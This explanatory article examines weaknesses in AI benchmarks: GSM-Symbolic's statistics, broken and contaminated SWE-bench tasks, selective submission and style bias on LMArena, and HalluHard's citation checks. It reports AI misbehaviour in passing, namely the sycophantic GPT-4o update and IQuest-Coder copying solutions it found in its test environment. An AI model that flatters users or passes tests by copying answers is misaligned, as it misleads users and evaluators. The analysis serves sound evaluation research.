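Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow. In the Apple study *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and used a program to generate 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The solution steps stay the same, so a model that can solve the original should be able to solve the rest. Generating questions this way takes little work, but all 5,000 are variations on the same 100.

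GSM-Symbolic reports that 21 of the 25 models tested scored higher on the original GSM8K questions than on a typical set of altered ones. A second experiment added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
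| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

(The full table seems to contain copying errors. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version scored 61% and 74% on the original questions, but they have identical averages and spreads on the changed ones.)

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drop from the first column to the second as a hint of contamination. They also hypothesized that current language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. That hypothesis made the paper famous, and it goes well beyond overfitting.

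### Statistical objections to the drop

Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 scores on the changed sets with its score on the original questions, which they treated as exact. Gemma2-9B scored 87% on the original questions and averaged 79.1% on the changed sets, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. The gap is about two standard errors in a test that allows for the uncertainty in the 87%, which comes from only 100 questions. Treating the 87% as exact makes the same gap nearly 19 standard errors.

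Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), which uses the Apple paper as a case study in weak statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critique's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question will get it right every time, whatever names it uses, so an ideal reasoner's score should not vary at all.

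The researchers are right that the models were inconsistent. For most of the models, they switched off random variation in the answers, so only the changes to the question could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. But the scores did not vary unusually much. Gemma2-9B's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with 4.1 if it had simply had a 79% chance of solving each question. A model that fails some versions of a question is unreliable, but it has not necessarily memorized the original.

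Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of a hard question don't count as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Accuracy changed significantly in only eight models. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result among 20 models, so the effect is probably real in some of the eight. The other 12 may also have had drops too small to detect with 100 templates.

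Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged the problem minor because models calculate accurately with numbers of that size. Gemma2-9B's calculations were correct 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. But if a problem takes four calculations and errors are independent, that difference would add up to about two points, a quarter of Gemma2-9B's drop in score.

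Phi-2's score no longer dropped when it wrote a short program for each problem and a computer did the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues argue that such a failure comes from arithmetic rather than reasoning. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. Their study covers only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

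### Irrelevant clauses and what recent models do with them

The much larger drops in the last column of the table need a different explanation. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

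*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many such errors are reasonable readings of an unclear question. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. One rejected clause mentions that an item was on sale for €12 last month, which leaves some doubt about which price to use.

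With all the clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by about as much as the models in the Apple study. With only the accepted clauses, the drops were between zero and two points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The post used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple ran its tests, so newer training can't be the reason GPT-4o improved when the questions became clearer.

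The filter may be partly circular, though. GPT-5.5 is a language model, and it may flag a clause as ambiguous for the same reason that other language models act on it. The two auditor models also disagreed, with one accepting 12% of the clauses and the other 36%, although the drops vanished under both. Human readers would be better judges. In some of Apple's published examples, the model also seems to have made a plain mistake. One question gives current prices and asks what Liam should pay now. It also mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview calculated his total from last year's prices.

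A set of 117 questions is large enough to rule out a 30-point drop in recent models' scores, but too small to rule out a drop of a few points. Grade-school arithmetic problems now do little to distinguish the leading models, and according to the post, solving them doesn't prove that a model can reason about harder mathematics.

### How hidden tests grade a code patch

Coding tasks appear to have an advantage over word problems because a computer can run the answer. SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a report of a fault or missing feature) that someone has already resolved through a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

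The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it writes a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second group already passed on the old code and should still pass, which confirms that the patch has broken nothing those tests cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

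Most of the weaknesses arise because a programmer wrote each task's tests to check one particular fix, not to accept every correct one. OpenAI knew of such faults in 2024, when it hired software engineers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified.

### The February 2026 audit

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. The company selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

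They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests checked for something the task didn't mention. For instance, one pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and the task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

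The 59.4% applies to tasks that models often failed, where unfair tests should be most common. The 82 tasks known to be faulty are 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept incomplete work, because models would tend to pass them and the audit excluded tasks that o3 passed every time.

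If no honest patch could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best score at the time. OpenAI calls the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so the actual limit may be slightly higher. Even so, differences between leading models had come to depend heavily on tasks that didn't measure programming skill.

### Signs that models had seen the answers

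Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI counted 31 such tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved, equal to 6.2 points on the benchmark. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models on every task for details that they could only have learned in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the task, in at least some cases. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

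These results establish exposure, but they don't measure how much it raised scores. A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. Knowledge of Django's release history is useful in ordinary programming, and an experienced Django developer would have it too. It is a problem for the benchmark because the task is supposed to measure whether a model can solve a new fault from the information given.

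OpenAI competes with the other companies on SWE-bench Verified, so a change of test could help or harm its own models. But it had helped build the benchmark, and it published evidence against its own model as well as its rivals'. Readers can also check the faulty tests it describes, since the projects are public.

### Errors that raise the score and errors that lower it

Leaked answers raise scores and tests that reject correct work lower them, so the two errors can partly cancel out. Suppose a model can solve 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%, without leaked answers. Unfair tests reject 60 of its correct patches, so its score falls to 58%. It has also memorized the fixes for 40 tasks that it would otherwise have failed, which raises its score to 66%. The final score is only four points below the true 70%, but 100 of the 500 results are misleading.

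The errors don't cancel in a comparison between models. A second model with the same skill that has never seen the fixes would score 58%, eight points lower. OpenAI points out that exposure to the original fix helps most when the task description omits a requirement, because the fix reveals it. Unfair tests therefore increase the advantage a model gets from contamination.

New tasks would reveal the leak, as GSM1k did for GSM8K, but only if their tests were as fair as the original ones. If the new tests were stricter, models that had never seen the original tasks would also score lower, and the drop would look like overfitting.

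### SWE-bench Pro and the July 2026 estimate

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder test, released by Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

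OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, five months after making it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had marked 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents examined these under a researcher's supervision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the full set). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

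The faults again cause both unfair failures and undeserved passes. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and some instructions are misleading. Other tests are too lax and accept incomplete work. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The agents may therefore have been better at noticing unfair failures than undeserved passes.

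The best score on the 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks. Only 482 to 531 are sound, depending on which count of broken tasks is right, so the model must have passed at least 56 to 105 broken ones. Some of those passes could come from lax tests, and others from lucky guesses about unstated requirements or from memory, but the score doesn't show which.

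In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, one person separately audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. That doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's higher estimate, which also includes tests that are too easy to pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied existing solutions.

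OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. People wrote the original issues and pull requests to work with each other, often over long discussions, so the text rarely works as a self-contained test question.

### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

A patch can also pass a fair test and still be unsuitable for use. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench, to review 296 patches written by AI models, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

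Maintainers also disagree with one another and reject some good work, so METR included human-written patches as a baseline. If maintainers accepted 80 of 100 sound human patches and 40 of 100 model patches, the model's acceptance rate relative to people would be 40/80, or 50%. METR's figure of roughly half already includes this kind of adjustment. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model.

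According to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a summary of METR's post, maintainers objected to poor code quality, patches that broke other code, and patches that failed at their main job. Better tests could have caught the last two problems. Poor quality is different, because SWE-bench was never presented as a measure of whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions.

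METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise the patch after comments from the maintainers. The models date from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, and the study covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate may differ for current models or other software. The result is still evidence against assuming that a model scoring 60% can finish 60% of real programming work without help.

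### IQuest-Coder and how to count a copied answer

Contamination can also occur during the test itself. IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, attracted attention when it beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a developer known as Xeophon then found that the test environment had apparently been misconfigured and gave the model access to existing solutions. The model had copied these solutions instead of working them out.

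The score was therefore not evidence that a small model could outperform larger ones at programming, or that it couldn't. New problems would not have prevented the error, because the answers were in the test environment rather than in the training data. News of the high score spread for several days before anyone found the fault. Even without a fault like this, SWE-bench results depend partly on the software that connects the model to its tools.

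Testers who find copied answers have to decide how to score them. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, including 60 where it copied the answer.

| Treatment of the 60 copied answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 400/500 | 80.0% |
| Leave those tasks out | 340/440 | 77.3% |
| Count them as failures | 340/500 | 68.0% |

The answers are the same in each row, but the score varies by 12 points. Counting copies as passes measures how often the model satisfied the grader. Counting them as failures is probably too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done equally well on them, which is too generous if it copied mainly when a task was hard. The best remedy is to fix the environment and run the 60 tasks again. If the other results stayed the same, the honest score would be between 68%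 and 80%.

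## LMArena: human votes and selective submission

On LMArena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, visitors write their own questions, compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The questions change every day, so they are harder to leak than those in GSM8K or SWE-bench Verified. The votes produce one of the most closely watched rankings in AI. But a vote shows only which answer somebody preferred, so a false answer can win if it reads well. Companies can also test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best one.

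### How votes become a rating

A visitor to LMArena types a prompt and sees two answers, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can then vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site's operators instead fit the votes to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that people also use to rate players in sports and games. It gives each model a positive strength π, and the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

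P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their contests. A program looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can then compare models that were never paired. If C has a strength of 0.5, A should beat C 86% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, points out that such comparisons work only if the prompts stay similar over time and enough shared opponents link the models.

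The published scores use a logarithmic scale like the one for chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model with a ten-point lead should win about 51%.

### False statements, length and formatting

Voters don't have to check facts, and people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Suppose two models respond to 100 prompts and split the votes evenly on 70. Neither can answer the other 30 correctly, so one gives plausible made-up answers and the other responds "I don't know." If voters spot one made-up answer in five and otherwise prefer the fuller response, the first model wins 24 of those 30 votes and 59 of the 100 overall, a lead of about 63 rating points. Binary grading would give both models zero on the 30 questions. Votes can therefore reward invention even more than accuracy scores do, because a wrong guess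 can earn credit too.

Some evidence suggests that people vote this way. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then had accuracy rated separately from other qualities. This made the language models better judges of accuracy but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings, so adding an "accuracy" button to the site might not help much. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show how often a false answer wins on LMArena.

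In August 2024, the site's operators introduced "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting influence the votes. It adds a term to the formula:

log(odds that A beats B) = log π<sub>A</sub> − log π<sub>B</sub> + *b* × (difference in style)

The program estimates *b* and the strengths together from all the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, *b* accounts for that advantage, so being wordy no longer raises a model's estimated strength. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that length had a far larger effect than headings, lists or bold type. They had wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. Anthropic's models moved up with the correction, according to the blogger Sean Goedecke.

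Arena later tried adding the number of emojis and the sentiment of each answer. Neither version corrects for how confident an answer sounds. This omission matters because models seldom signal doubt when they are wrong, as Sadi and colleagues found.

Style control may also penalise some models unfairly, and adding more features can't fix this. Long answers may win partly because they contain more useful information, and votes alone can't separate that from a preference for length. The correction also has no term for truth, so it doesn't adjust the vote between a true answer and a false one with the same length and formatting.

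### What votes measure well

Many requests, such as those for a wedding toast or a simpler explanation, have no single right answer. The person asking is the best judge of the reply, and no reference answer could replace that judgment. Voters can also check some things directly, such as whether a program runs or a poem rhymes. Because the voting is blind, a company's reputation can't influence it. In slides for a conference talk, Singh and colleagues, who are critics of the site, describe large-scale evaluation by users as a potentially valuable signal if the organisers do it right.

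The votes reflect who visits the site and what they ask. Singh and colleagues note that developers are over-represented. One released sample of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. The mix also changes over time, with the share of prompts in English falling from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. A high rank is good evidence that these visitors like a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the model would suit, for example, a law firm.

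### The best of ten equal variants

For the audit, Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million contests between 243 models. They found that a developer could enter several anonymous variants of an unreleased model, see their scores and publish only one. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. The team saw no private tests by academic labs.

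Choosing the best score creates a bias even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the variant's true level plus a random error, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different result. The highest score probably belongs to a variant that had good luck. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of *m* scores should exceed the true level by

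∫ *x* × *m* × φ(*x*) × Φ(*x*)<sup>*m*−1</sup> d*x*

standard errors, where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below *x*. For ten variants, this comes to 1.54.

To convert that into points, we need the standard error. It is about 347 / √*n* points after *n* votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes, if we ignore ties and assume evenly matched opponents of known strength.

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | In points, at 1,000 votes each |
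|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 standard errors | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 standard errors | 25 |

A developer with ten identical variants can therefore expect to publish a score 17 points too high, while a rival with a single entry can expect no such gain. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

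LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gap between the two scores is ordinary statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlap. This is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits that noise.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated variants from a family with an average score of 1,200. In one part of the paper they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both describe the same set-up, since more variants should give a larger gain. LMArena replies that the result depends on how much the simulated scores vary, and that the team chose this amount arbitrarily. It calculates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formulas above give about 14, so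 LMArena's figure is plausible if all the variants are equally good.

If the variants differ in quality, picking the best one raises the score by more than luck alone would. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about two standard errors. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence is fair as long as the developer releases the winning version and voters' preferences match what users need.

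New votes also reduce the part that comes from luck. If a variant wins with 1,000 private votes and then collects 2,000 more after its release, the private votes make up only a third of the total, and an expected excess of 17 points shrinks to about six. If the operators discard the private votes, the excess disappears.

### Who gets the prompts

A private test also gives the developer a sample of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

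LMArena disputed the audit's figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because they count different models as open. The audit's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

These data are useful partly because some prompts recur. Of the December 2024 prompts that Cohere received, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on data containing different shares of LMArena conversations. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

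| Share of LMArena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human votes, so nobody knows how many points the same training would add on the live site. Singh and colleagues had already argued that rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on the site. But that match is for models in general and might not hold for a model trained on prompts of exactly this kind.

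*The Leaderboard Illusion* interprets the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting. The scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and practice at answering chat requests wouldn't be expected to raise them. A better test would use new requests from people who don't visit LMArena. If the gain disappeared on those requests, the model would have learned patterns specific to LMArena rather than how to help users.

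Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that the audit began after they noticed the site was showing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. LMArena also has an interest, since its influence depends on developers and the public trusting the ranking.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, soon after its 27 private tests. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, advertised an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Llama 4 Maverick. That score put it second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version that people could download was a different one, as researchers discovered from the fine print in Meta's materials, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

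LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder reported that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the version that Meta had released, it came 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Tech Edition, *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). Luck in choosing among variants can't explain most of that drop, because the two versions wrote in clearly different styles.

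Meta explained that it had tested a version designed for chat, which it had disclosed, though not prominently. LMArena replied that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this model was customised for human preference. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores, according to Neowin. But in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving Meta on bad terms, but his description fits what LMArena had already found.

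### How the rules have changed

LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But in the same reply, it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so smaller labs may not have known this.

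The operators have since changed several rules. In July 2025, they began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often, so that frequent appearances don't distort the scores. That September, they began labelling any model that had first competed anonymously "preliminary" until it had collected enough votes after its release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records these changes and some newly discovered biases. In May 2026, for example, the operators found that voters in one type of contest favoured the answer on the left, and added a correction to the formula.

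The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A model must be publicly available to appear on the leaderboard. A developer who wants a score published up to two weeks early must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The site now usually shows all public models equally often, whereas in September 2025 it still favoured those with high scores.

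LMArena has not met two of its critics' main requests. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw the ones they don't like. Readers can see from the preliminary label that luck may have inflated a score, but they can't see how many variants the developer tried.

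Arena has also begun to measure some failures without relying on votes for the better answer. In October 2026, it launched an Alignment Index, which tracks problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. The index covers only models working as agents, so an answer containing an invented fact can still win a vote in an ordinary chat.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

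Developers also run their own preference tests before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI used one to help decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company had to withdraw the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, so that it agreed with users even when that meant saying something false. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

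During training, OpenAI rewards a model for replies that do well on several measures. The update added a measure based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked helpful separately, but together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compared a small group's reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, so they had no figures to support their concern. OpenAI sided with the users' reactions and later described this as "the wrong call".

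A larger A/B test would not have helped. More votes reduce the lead that one of ten equal variants can gain by luck, but if people enjoy being told they are right, more votes only make the flattering model's lead more certain. Timing may matter too, since a user can like a reply today and regret following it next month. In its first statement, which Willison also quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

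OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April, changed the model's system prompt on the 27th and started restoring the old version on the 28th. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block launches over behaviour problems, including hallucination, even when A/B test results are good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model.

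## HalluHard: long answers, follow-up questions and citations

People who vote for a long answer full of references have rarely opened them. Tests like SimpleQA don't check references either, because each question asks for one short fact and the conversation ends with the answer. These tests therefore miss cases where a model carries a mistake from one answer into the next, or cites a real document for a claim that the document doesn't contain.

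Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built *HalluHard* to catch both, using conversations in which models have to cite their sources. Existing tests were also becoming too easy. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. On LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented subjects, the GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of about 1% even without search. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning but no search has a hallucination rate of 64.8%.

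### Three answers, each with sources

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. Two hundred of the legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), which assessed the reliability of leading AI legal research tools. Fan and colleagues tested general-purpose models instead, so their legal results don't apply to those tools.

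GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations, and the other half had 5 to 30. It wrote the medical questions from published clinical guidelines. Experts in each field then reviewed the questions.

After the first answer, another language model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. The model being tested sees the whole conversation each time. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

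To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and checked five randomly chosen claims from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject. The model judge, GPT-5-mini with reasoning, searches the web, opens web pages and PDFs, and compares each claim with about 1,500 words of the most relevant text.

An older checker, SAFE, uses only the snippets that a search engine displays. In one case, it rejected a claim about particle physics because the snippets didn't mention it, but HalluHard's judge found support for the claim in the full article.

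Programming answers seldom cite sources, so for these the judge reads the whole answer and looks for made-up packages, imports and functions. A single fabrication, such as calling a real function with an option it doesn't have, fails the answer.

### Whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim

In law, research and medicine, the judge checks whether each claim's source exists as cited and whether that source supports everything the claim says. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

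HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives an example in which a model states that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper by Wei and colleagues. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but the paper requires SimpleQA's questions to have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the reference was real would have missed the error.

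On research questions, web search reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty citation from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share of claims that their source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. These figures overlap, because a claim with a faulty citation nearly always counts as unsupported too. Subtracting the share with faulty citations from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that have a sound citation but aren't supported by the source.

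| Research questions | Faulty citation | Real source, claim unsupported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search removed most of the faulty citations for both models, but GPT-5.2 cited real sources for unsupported claims almost as often with search as without. If the judge had checked only whether sources existed, it would have measured an error rate of 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with search, even though more than half of the model's claims still failed.

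Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with search, and part of its lead may come from citing sources that are easier to read and check. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT cited more research papers, which are often available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open. The judge may also have more trouble finding the right passage in a long paper than in an encyclopedia entry. A researcher might still prefer a reference to the original paper.

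### What the 60% and the 30% include

Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
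| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

(Both the paper's introduction and the website put the two models at about 30% with search, but the paper's own results give 38.2% for GPT-5.2.)

Search helped Claude a great deal in research and medicine, which account for most of its improvement. It did not help Claude in programming or GPT-5.2 in law, where hallucination rates rose slightly, though both increases are small enough to be chance.

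The average also mixes two denominators. In law, research and medicine, the rate is a share of the claims the judge extracted and could check. In programming, it is a share of whole answers. Claude's 29% in medicine means that about three in ten claims failed, while its 29% in programming means that about three in ten answers contained at least one invention.

A claim can fail HalluHard's check and still be true. Under the instructions for law, the judge must reject a citation if any detail is wrong and a claim if the source supports only part of it. Fan and colleagues describe the instructions for research and medicine as similar. In one research answer, the judge rejected a reference because the model gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645. A lawyer filing citations in court would want to know about such mistakes, but someone asking about a treatment would care more about whether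 the statement was true, which HalluHard doesn't measure separately.

This strict standard doesn't quite match the paper's definition of hallucination. Like Bang and colleagues, Fan and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination if neither the model's training data nor the material in the conversation supports it. Outsiders can't search the training data, so the benchmark checks citations instead. But a model may learn a fact from one document and cite another that doesn't support it, so the citation fails even though the training data supports the claim.

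Leaving out citations can also make a model look better. The judge extracts only claims with a cited source and skips expressions of uncertainty. A model that ignored the instruction to cite its claims and gave sources only for its safest statements would get a lower hallucination rate, however many errors the rest of the answer contained. The rate should therefore be reported with a count of uncited claims, just as SimpleQA's error rate among attempted answers should come with a count of unattempted questions.

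All of these models date from 2025, and both companies have since released stronger ones. Newer models did better within the period the paper covers. Without reasoning or search, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 had an average hallucination rate of 71.8%, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, had a rate of 58.8%. The current leaders may well have lower rates, but we can't tell how much lower from the 2025 results.

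### How accurate the judge is

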